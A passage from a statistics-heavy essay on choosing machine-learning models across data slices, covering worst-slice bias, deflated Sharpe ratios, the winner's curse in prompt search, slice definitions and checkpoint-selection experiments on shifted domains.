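The formulas also treat the model as fixed. A developer who is choosing a training recipe and will retrain the model must allow for differences between runs. On Camelyon17, results at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. Investors have a related problem when they build portfolios from machine-learning forecasts. Barendse and Cheng (2026) show in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* that ignoring errors in those forecasts can invalidate the usual confidence intervals. Their correction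 widened some intervals and narrowed others, so the extra uncertainty doesn't always weaken the evidence for a strategy.

### The lowest score is usually too low

Selecting by the worst slice avoids estimating a standard deviation, but the measured minimum is biased downward. As noted earlier, it averages 76.7% for a model that is 80% accurate on all five slices. The bias is 3.3 points because the lowest of five independent normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations below their mean.

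The bias can affect which model is chosen because it is largest for models with even performance. Suppose a second model is 90% accurate at four hospitals and 77.5% accurate at the fifth. Its lowest score almost always comes from the fifth hospital, so its measured worst accuracy has very little bias and averages 77.5%. The first model's measured worst accuracy is 0.8 points lower on average, even though its true worst accuracy is 2.5 points higher.

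Averaging the two lowest scores reduces the first model's bias from 3.3 to 2.3 points. Shrinkage can reduce it further. It moves each slice score towards the model's mean in proportion to the share of the observed variance that is noise, which is 4% for A, 13% for C and 100% for B. After shrinkage, the lowest scores are 66.8 for A, 78.8 for C and 80 for B.

This correction breaks the tie between B and C in B's favour, even though C's measured score is at least as high as B's at every hospital. It adjusts each model separately, without comparing their scores at each hospital, so it is better suited to estimating how a model will do at its worst hospital than to choosing between models tested on the same patients.

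### The best of many candidates

Choosing the candidate with the highest score biases the estimate upward. Suppose all 64 candidates are truly 80% accurate at every hospital. Each candidate's average over five hospitals has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 64 averages will be about 83%. If we instead choose the candidate with the highest minimum across hospitals, its measured minimum will be about 80.7%. This is close to the true 80% only because, with 64 candidates, the upward bias from selection nearly cancels the downward bias of the minimum.

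Sharpe ratios perform worse. With a reference level of 70, a typical candidate would have a ratio of about 4 and the highest would have a ratio of about 13, even though the candidates are identical. The highest ratio would usually go to the candidate whose five sampling errors happened to be similar.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for investors who try many strategies and report the best. It compares the winner's ratio with the ratio that the best of N strategies would be expected to reach by luck. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives this hurdle as

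√V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

V is the variance of an estimated ratio, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform used earlier. With 545 trials and 139 days of data, the hurdle was 0.26 per day, far above the daily ratio of any strategy in the study. The deflated Sharpe ratio then turns the winner's margin over the hurdle into a probability. A value of 0.5 means that the winner matches what luck alone would produce. The best of 901 trading rules in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reached 0.423.

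For model selection, zero skill is better defined as matching the model already in use than as scoring 70%, which B and C clearly beat. If the model in use is B, C's mean lead is 4 points and its information ratio is 0.70, with the variance computed by dividing by K − 1. The hurdle is 0.67 if C was the best of five candidates and 0.88 if it was the best of ten. Whether the same five scores count as better than luck therefore depends on how many models the developer tried. These hurdles are only rough because V comes from a large-sample formula.

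Candidate models are rarely independent trials. Many differ in only one setting, and they usually share the same validation examples, so their errors are correlated. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore bases the correction on an estimate of the number of effectively independent trials instead of the number of configurations. Sixty-four configurations that produce nearly identical models might count as only a few trials.

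The deflated ratio also adjusts for skewness. Model A does badly at one hospital, which gives its scores a skewness of −1.4 and raises the standard error of its ratio by about 40% at a reference level of 70. But the skewness of five scores always lies between −1.5 and 1.5, even if the population of hospitals is far more skewed. The adjustment also does not account for a rare disaster that none of the five hospitals experienced.

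The Sharpe information criterion addresses a different kind of search, in which someone adjusts continuous parameters to maximise the ratio. For example, a hospital group might send shares of its cases to three different models and choose the shares that give the highest ratio. Paulsen and Söhl separate the resulting optimism into noise fit, which makes the measured ratio too high, and estimation error, which makes the chosen settings worse than the best ones. Their estimate of the ratio on new data is

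measured ratio − k / (T × measured ratio),

where k is the number of parameters and T is the length of the data. With five parameters, ten years of data and a measured annual ratio of 1, the estimate is 0.5. The size of such losses depends on the complexity of the model. In a simulated commodity-trading study with many parameters, Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, found that strategies kept only about 30% of their ratio after a ten-year backtest.

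The criterion assumes that the variances and correlations of returns are known without error. Paulsen and Söhl consider this close to the truth in finance, where frequent observations make it possible to estimate variability much more precisely than average returns. With five hospitals, the assumption is far from true. For two parameters and five slices, the criterion would lower a ratio of 0.7 to 0.13 but a ratio of 6.3 only to 6.26. The higher ratio gets the smaller correction even though it depends more on an uncertain estimate of the spread.

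### The winner's curse in language-model benchmarks

Developers of language models face the same selection problem when they try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best result. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "winner's curse" for the gap between the winning prompt's reported score and its expected performance on new questions. They argue that developers should report the performance of the whole search procedure, meaning how well the prompt it returns would do on new questions, averaged over repeated searches.

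Their method, SIREN, begins after the search has produced a fixed shortlist, and it uses questions that played no part in the search:

1. Split these questions at random into a scoring set and a held-out set.
2. Use the scoring set to give each candidate a weight, with better candidates weighted more heavily.
3. Compute the weighted average of the candidates' held-out scores.
4. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

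Randomly reweighting the questions then gives a confidence interval that captures their effect on both the choice of weights and the final score. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, reporting the winner's score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

In the main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, which runs from 0 to 1. A candidate with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 52.5% against a rival with 70%, so the estimate describes something close to a random pick from the shortlist. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted rule can have a different target from the prompt the search returns. Their theory requires weights that change smoothly, so it doesn't directly cover a developer who always deploys the top candidate.

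A developer can apply the same basic precaution to hospitals by choosing a model with half of each hospital's validation examples and reporting its scores on the other half. This keeps the choice of model from inflating the scores through chance differences in which patients were sampled, but it raises the standard error at each hospital from 2.8 to 4 points. The scores can still be inflated by chance in which hospitals were sampled, because the same five appear in both halves.

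### How much data worst-group selection needs

Noise can make selecting by worst-group loss counterproductive even for someone who cares only about the worst group. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this in *Shaky Prepend* with a simulation of multi-group learning, where one predictor must do well on many overlapping groups. They tuned several algorithms once by total loss and once by worst-group loss, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

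With 26,000 training points, tuning by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance, although for one algorithm, Sleeping Expert, the gain was slight and total loss rose substantially. With 260 points the results were unreliable. Tuning Sleeping Expert by worst-group loss could even produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning it by total loss. The paper recommends tuning for the measure that matters when there is enough validation data, and otherwise tuning by total loss.

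The simulation was designed to make the two criteria conflict, and the likely worst group was also the smallest. Training data shrank along with the sample, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noisy selection. Sleeping Expert is randomised, which adds to the instability. The experiment shows that worst-group tuning can backfire, but 260 is not a general threshold.

The experiments with Just Train Twice are more encouraging. Besides the Waterbirds result described earlier, they showed that worst-group accuracy on CelebA did not fall when the validation set was cut to 993 images, a twentieth of its full size (82.2%, against 81.1% with the full set). Only about nine of those images would have shown a blond man if blond men were as rare there as in the training data.

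A small labelled set can rule out a very poor candidate even if it can't rank the good ones. With nine images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 13 points, but settings in that search differed by far more. Tuning by average accuracy had given 40.6% on the worst group, about 40 points lower. For two models that far apart, around ten examples from the group are enough to make the gap two standard errors. Separating 80% from 75% as clearly takes more than 500, or fewer if the models tend to make mistakes on the same examples.

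### Who draws the slices

Even with unlimited data, most of these criteria depend on how someone divides the data into slices. Suppose hospitals 1 and 5 belong to one organisation and the developer reports them as a single slice. Model A's scores of 94% and 66% become one score of 80%, B's two scores become 80% and C's become 87%. In the table below, the merged slice counts twice in the mean and standard deviation because it has twice as many patients. As in the original example, the standard deviations are calculated with a divisor of five, the total weight.

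| Criterion | Five slices: A | B | C | Hospitals 1 and 5 merged: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Standard deviation | 10.2 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 81.2 |
| Worst slice | 66 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 80 |

The models and patients are the same, but B drops from first to last under the variance penalty. Model A, which had by far the worst slice, now ties for the best one. Only the mean stays the same, because each slice is weighted by its number of patients. If the slices were weighted equally, A's mean would rise to 87.5.

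Merging slices can never increase the weighted standard deviation or lower the worst score, because the merged slice's score is an average of the original scores. Someone can therefore make a model look more robust by choosing broad slices, or more fragile by splitting them. Smaller slices also give noisier scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% everywhere, dividing 1,000 examples into 20 slices of 50 instead of five slices of 200 lowers the expected worst score from about 77% to about 69%.

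Some splitting is necessary because a broad slice can hide a serious failure on a rare type of patient. But the number of possible slices grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, which would leave about one example in each. One advantage of slicing by hospital is that the boundaries exist before anyone trains a model. When developers have to define the groups themselves, fixing the definitions and a minimum size before looking at any scores at least prevents the choice of slices from favouring a particular candidate.

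## Whether stable models hold up on unseen data

Five hospitals give only a rough estimate of how much a model's scores vary. A rough estimate could still be useful if the models it favours do better at new hospitals, and only an experiment can show whether they do. A proper test has five steps:

1. Train the candidates and fix the list.
2. Score every candidate on each source slice.
3. Apply each selection criterion to those scores, so that each criterion picks one model.
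4. Measure the chosen models on an unseen domain, and compare them with each other and with the oracle choice.
5. Repeat the comparison on many unseen domains.

When a study compares V-REx with ordinary training, the candidate models change along with the selection criterion, so any difference may come from the training. The oracle, which picks the candidate with the best target score, shows how much a better choice could have gained. Suppose the average picks a model that scores 80% on the target and a stability rule picks one that scores 81%. The stability rule captured most of the available improvement if the best candidate scores 81.5%, but both rules chose poorly if it scores 92%.

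The last step is the hardest because it requires many independent target domains. If the performance gap between the models that two rules choose has a standard deviation of 3 points across target domains, an average gain of half a point reaches two standard errors only after (2 × 3/0.5)² = 144 independent domains. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and PACS has only four domains.

None of the studies below tests whether models with a high Sharpe-type ratio across slices hold up on unseen data. Ye and colleagues ran a closely related test and found gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points on hidden domains, while Lyu and colleagues found mixed results with a similar design. Both measured the stability of a network's features rather than the spread of its scores. Goulet Coulombe computed Sharpe ratios from scores, but over quarters rather than slices, and he was not testing a selection rule.

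### Trading strategies after the backtest

Investors usually compute a Sharpe ratio from a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past prices, and then see how the strategy performs on new prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtest results with performance on new prices for 888 trading algorithms.

LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, compares backtests covering 2010 to 2015 with results from June 2015 to February 2016. Individual performance statistics from the backtest explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results, and for annual returns the correlation was negative. If the correlation were positive, an R² of 2% would correspond to a correlation of 0.14, and a strategy two standard deviations above average in the backtest would be expected to end up only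 about 0.3 standard deviations above average afterwards.

Part of this weakness comes from noise in the later results. An annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.2 when measured over eight months, compared with about 0.45 over a five-year backtest. If each strategy's true annual ratio stayed constant, and these ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 across strategies, the backtest ratio would explain only about 8% of the variation in the later one, even if nobody had tuned a strategy to past prices. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it would explain about 1%. The figure that Wiecki and colleagues found is therefore compatible with badly overfitted backtests, but also with backtests that were not overfitted, if the strategies were all about equally good.

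Other evidence does point to overfitting. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies developed and promoted by investment banks, where the median deterioration between backtest and live trading was 73%. Banks have little reason to promote a strategy with a poor backtest, so the winner's curse predicts a fall. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying relatively few configurations is enough to produce a high simulated performance, and criticises analysts for rarely reporting how many they tried. But a general deterioration doesn't show that the ranking was useless. If every strategy's ratio fell by 73%, the strategy with the best backtest would still be the best one to buy.

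Another reason the trading record transfers poorly to hospitals is that a different part of the ratio is uncertain. In trading it is the average return, and with five hospitals it is the spread, so a ratio could fail in either setting but from different causes.

### Sixteen models and hundreds of reviewers

In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict the star ratings of Amazon, IMDB and Yelp reviews from their text, treating each reviewer as a slice. No reviewer appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The test sets had 1,334 reviewers for Amazon, 560 for IMDB and 522 for Yelp.

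The 16 candidates were versions of one language model that differed in two settings of Just Train Twice. The researchers ranked them on the validation reviewers separately by average accuracy, accuracy for the worst reviewer, accuracy at the 10th percentile, and versions of discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure from search-engine research. They then checked how closely each ranking agreed with the ranking by worst-reviewer accuracy on the test data.

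DCG usually measures how well a search engine puts the most relevant documents first. Here it ranks groups from highest loss to lowest, divides the loss in position i by log₂(i + 1), and adds up the results for the worst groups, so the worst group has a weight of 1 and the next 0.63. Because the weights depend on position and are never negative, reducing a group's loss can't make a model's DCG worse. Lower is better, and C has the lowest DCG on the error rates of the two worst slices, at 34.6, compared with 35.2 for B and 41.6 for A.

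With hundreds of groups, the weights soon become almost equal, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the groups at whole percentiles, for instance the worst reviewer and those at the 1st to 10th percentiles.

They reported agreement as the distance d between two lists of ranks. For 16 models without ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − d²/680, which gives the approximate values below. Random rankings would have an average correlation of zero.

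| Validation criterion | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst reviewer | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Average | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 10th percentile | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| DCG, percentiles 0 to 10 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| DCG, percentiles 0 to 50 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Worst-reviewer accuracy on validation data was a surprisingly poor predictor of worst-reviewer accuracy on test data. On Amazon it ranked the models no better than chance, and on Yelp average accuracy was a better predictor. The worst reviewer in one sample is a different person from the worst reviewer in the next. On Yelp, ordinary training scored 34% for its worst validation reviewer and 18% for its worst test reviewer, while its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.0%. A score that combines several low-accuracy groups depends less on one unusual reviewer. It also breaks ties, which is useful because more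 than a third of the 16 models had identical worst-reviewer accuracies.

These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. A rank correlation over 16 unrelated models has a standard error of about 0.26, which is larger than every gap between criteria on IMDB and Yelp. The best version of DCG also varied by dataset, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many groups to include.

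The design meets some of the requirements for a proper test, since the candidates were fixed and every criterion used the same validation data. But the researchers reported agreement between whole rankings, which can be high even if the top model is a poor choice. On IMDB and Yelp, they drew the validation and test reviewers at random from the same unfamiliar pool. A developer with only source data would not have had such a pool, so the experiment is closer to tuning on a sample of the target.

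Their Amazon results allow a small test of model selection, because ten training methods have scores on both the validation and the test reviewers. The method with the highest validation average also had the highest test average, 72.2%, and scored 12.0% for its worst test reviewer. Three methods tied for the highest worst-reviewer accuracy in validation. On the test data, they scored 14.7%, 14.7% and 17.3% for the worst reviewer, with averages between 70.2% and 71.5%. Selecting for worst-reviewer accuracy on the test data itself would have given 18.7%.

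Each rule therefore did better on the measure it used, as in the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, each Amazon reviewer had only 75 test reviews, so the gain from 12.0% to 14.7% is two more correctly classified reviews from one person, while the average fell by at least 0.7 points over about 100,000 reviews.

The same study comes closest to using a Sharpe ratio across slices. Liu, Zhang and colleagues summarised the test results by dividing each method's mean accuracy by its standard error across reviewers. Dividing that figure by the square root of the number of reviewers gives a Sharpe ratio with a reference level of zero. On Amazon, this ratio is 5.0 for ordinary training and 5.3 for one of their own methods, which has lower average accuracy (70.1% against 71.9%). They used their measure to describe finished results, so it is not evidence that choosing a model for its high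 ratio on validation data leads to a better choice.

### Choosing among nearly equal checkpoints

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (September 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers trained each network once and saved it every 100 steps, and these checkpoints were the fixed set of candidates. They used five training methods, including ordinary training, group DRO and V-REx, on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. With four hidden domains per dataset and nine combinations of settings and random seeds, there were 540 runs with 51 checkpoints each.

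The usual rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest source-validation accuracy. The proposed rule shortlists every checkpoint within half a percentage point of that maximum, then picks the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable. It measures reliability with a calibration error computed class by class and with the negative log-likelihood. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, for example, and the negative log-likelihood is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. The rule rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 within the shortlist, takes the worse of the two values for each checkpoint, and chooses the checkpoint where that value is lowest.

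Neither measure shows how much a model's results vary between domains. The rule averages each measure over the source domains before ranking, so a checkpoint with good calibration in two domains and poor calibration in a third can tie with one that is mediocre in all three. The experiment is still relevant because it tests whether a second criterion can improve the choice among models of similar accuracy, which is a general idea behind risk-adjusted selection.

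The researchers developed the rule on PACS and then applied it to the other two datasets. They chose how to combine the two measures later, but the alternatives gave almost the same results. Accuracies in the table are percentages on the hidden domains. The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, new rule | Calibration error, usual rule | Calibration error, new rule |
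|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 60.87 | 61.06 | 2.77 | 2.48 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.74 | 42.97 | 9.10 | 8.90 |
| PACS (development) | 80.73 | 80.55 | 1.63 | 1.59 |

Over the 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, target accuracy rose by 0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.50), which could easily be chance. Including PACS reduces the gain to 0.08 points. Calibration improved slightly, and the interval for the change in its error (−0.40 to −0.09) excludes zero. The square root of the average calibration error, a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from about 24.4 to 23.9 percentage points.

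The averages hide large gains and losses. The rule picked a different checkpoint from the usual one in 264 of the 540 runs. The new choice was less accurate on the target in 118 of these, by at least one point in 76. The interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 360 runs as independent although they share only eight hidden domains. The study gives no oracle accuracy, so the results don't show how much a perfect rule could have gained.

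Accuracy hardly changed because source accuracy had almost no relation to target accuracy within the shortlist. In runs with at least three eligible checkpoints, the average rank correlation was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. Accuracy on the line is of little help in choosing among models this similar, so a developer loses little accuracy by using another criterion. The reliability ranking carried over to the target fairly well on Office-Home, with a correlation of 0.51, but barely on the other two datasets (0.09 and 0.11).

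A half-point tolerance limits only the loss in measured source accuracy. The study also derives a loose guarantee for true source accuracy. With 51 checkpoints and 500 validation images in each of three source domains, a developer can be 95% confident that the chosen checkpoint is within 10.6 points of the best. The guarantee does not cover accuracy on the target domain.

### What happens without an accuracy floor

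The shortlist was essential. When the researchers ranked all 51 checkpoints by class-wise calibration error alone, they selected the network from before any training on the task in 95.6% of the Office-Home runs. Target accuracy averaged 1.9%. Office-Home has 65 classes, so random guessing would be right about 1.5% of the time. The network is well calibrated before training because it gives every class a probability of roughly 1/65 and is right about once in 65 attempts.

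This is the uniformly poor but stable model from the discussion of domain penalties, and here a real selection rule chose it in nearly every run. Selecting by negative log-likelihood avoided this problem, because a low value requires high probabilities for the correct answers. Using negative log-likelihood alone lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on Office-Home and 0.7 on PACS, but did not lower it on Terra Incognita.

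Even with the floor in place, other techniques improved results more than the new rule did. Temperature scaling adjusts a finished model's confidence with one number, without changing its answers. In a separate set of runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, it lowered the calibration error of the usual rule's choice from 5.58 to 5.00, while the new rule alone lowered it to 5.48. After temperature scaling, the two rules had almost the same calibration error. In a rerun on Office-Home, averaging the weights of several checkpoints raised target accuracy to 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for the new rule and 60.9% for the usual one.

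The choice of validation data also mattered more than the choice of criterion. The researchers tried leave-one-domain-out validation for ordinary training and V-REx. Choosing by accuracy on the held-out domains gave about the same target accuracy as the reliability rule with ordinary validation, but it lowered a more conventional calibration error, the average absolute gap, by 2.8 points. Adding the reliability ranking lowered that error by another 0.6 points. For a hospital group, this suggests testing candidate models at hospitals not used in training first, then refining the formula that combines the scores. However, leave-one-domain-out validation required 216 additional training runs.

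### A variance penalty used for selection

The same study includes a small comparison that is directly relevant to penalising differences between domains. PAIR, an earlier method, scores candidates by their training objective, including any penalty, such as V-REx's variance penalty. The researchers adapted two versions of PAIR and applied them to the 36 V-REx runs for each dataset. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

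| Selection rule | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest source accuracy | 57.4 | 79.8 | 41.7 |
| PAIR, with validation-accuracy filter | 57.4 | 80.0 | 41.4 |
| PAIR, other version | 50.0 | 70.1 | 40.0 |
| Reliability rule | 57.6 | 80.3 | 41.8 |

With the filter, the penalty barely changed average accuracy, and it changed accuracy on the worst hidden domain by only 0.3, 0.6 and −0.6 points. The other version lost 7.4, 9.7 and 1.8 points of average accuracy.

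These figures are some of the most relevant evidence on whether a variance penalty selects better models, and they do not show that it does. However, the evidence is limited. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* describes the comparison as a diagnostic that does not reproduce PAIR in its original setting. V-REx had already brought the losses closer together during training, which may leave less variation to penalize at selection time. A penalty on the spread of validation scores could do better or worse when used to choose among ordinarily trained models.

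### Signals from inside the network

A model's internal features might separate the best candidates when source scores can't. In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) link each source image to its nearest neighbours of the same class in the model's feature space. They measure how the resulting graph is connected, how regular its neighbourhoods are, and whether it contains gaps or loops. Each checkpoint's score is a weighted sum of these measurements, and a lower score is meant to be better. To set the weights without target data, they require the score to stay the same when they rotate the features or add slight noise, and to get worse when they shuffle the labels.

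Their main test used 21 checkpoints from one training run on CIFAR-10 and measured target accuracy on a later attempt to recreate the CIFAR-10 test set. The score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with target accuracy, and it picked the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy, 89.75%. That looks like the best result of any rule in these studies.

But the selection results compare only geometric scores and omit source accuracy, the obvious baseline. During a single training run, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data tends to rise together, so many quantities that change steadily with training will rank the checkpoints well. One component of the score, used alone, selected a checkpoint with the same 89.75% accuracy.

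Hazratian and colleagues examined this problem in a secondary experiment on classifying research papers, where the target papers came from later years. One topological measure had a correlation of 0.96 with target accuracy, but this fell to −0.29 after they controlled for training length and validation accuracy. Another measure's correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.37. Most of the apparent predictive power therefore came from the progress of training, which a developer can track without topological measures.

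Another of their conclusions may be an artifact of how the software broke a tie. They tested the 21 checkpoints on images with five levels of corruption and treated the results as 105 candidates. Removing one part of the training objective appeared to lower the selected candidate's accuracy from 92.5% to 70.5%. But these are exactly the accuracies of the full method's chosen checkpoint at the mildest and most severe corruption. A score that uses only source data is the same at all five levels, so each checkpoint's five candidates tie, and the drop probably reflects which one the software picked.

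### Ranking models and stopping their training

A criterion can also hurt a model by ending training too early. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared validation criteria used in two ways. In the first, training ran to the end and the criterion ranked all the checkpoints. In the second, training stopped once the criterion had not improved for 20 passes through the data, and the best checkpoint so far was kept. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the results concern sampling noise, not distribution shift.

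The table shows one case, networks trained with cross-entropy on 26 tabular datasets and judged by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally. Each figure is the 95th percentile of the relative performance loss, in percent, compared with the best checkpoint in the whole run, so one run in 20 did at least this badly.

| Criterion on validation data | Ranking a complete run | Also deciding when to stop |
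|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 itself | 17.1 | 43.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| C-Loss | 21.8 | 38.7 |
| PolyLoss | 31.2 | 33.7 |

No criterion was best throughout the study. Macro-F1 was the best criterion for ranking finished checkpoints but the worst for deciding when to stop training. For accuracy on the same datasets, the best stopping signal was C-Loss, an alternative to cross-entropy.

A likely reason is that scores based on counting correct answers change in steps, and the steps are larger when the validation set is small. This would affect worst-slice accuracy more than most scores. On a slice of 50 patients it changes by 2 points at a time, so 20 passes could easily go by without a strict improvement while training is still useful. A developer who wants to select by the worst slice can avoid this by saving checkpoints throughout a full run and ranking them afterwards.

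The losses are measured against a demanding oracle. On the tabular datasets, the oracle was the checkpoint, out of 20,000, that scored best on a test set that could contain as few as 100 examples, so part of its advantage was luck on those examples. Under distribution shift, the gap between a selected model and the oracle includes the same kind of luck, so a rule that falls two points short may be closer to the best achievable choice than it appears.

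### Why no rule can work for every target

More experiments could show which rule does best on typical shifts, but no experiment could find one that always works. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* includes a short proof of this. The proof starts with two candidates that disagree on some input, such as an image that model A labels as tumour and model C labels as normal. It then assumes two target hospitals where every case is that image. The correct label is "tumour" at the first hospital and "normal" at the second.

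Model A is right every time at the first hospital and wrong every time at the second, and Model C does the opposite. The developer's source data are the same in both situations, so a rule based only on those data must make the same choice each time. Choosing at random doesn't help, because no rule can be certain to pick A and also certain to pick C. The argument applies to rules that use average accuracy, worst-slice accuracy, or any ratio or penalty.

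Hospitals like these don't exist, and the proof works only because it allows any target. In practice, it means that every selection rule depends on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had argued.

The study also gives a condition under which a source ranking carries over to the target. It expresses each model's target score as a shared increasing function of its source score, plus a model-specific residual. A model that leads another on the source data will also lead on the target if the gap between their source scores, after the function is applied to each, is larger than any difference between their residuals.

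The condition looks hard to meet for models A and C. A leads by 2 points on average, but at hospital 5 it scored 20 points below its own average while C scored only 6 below. Their residuals there differed by 14 points, which put C 12 points ahead. If the sixth hospital resembles the first four, A will probably do better. A second criterion can improve the choice only if it predicts the residuals at the new hospital, and A's large spread helps predict them only if whatever went wrong at hospital 5 is likely to happen again.
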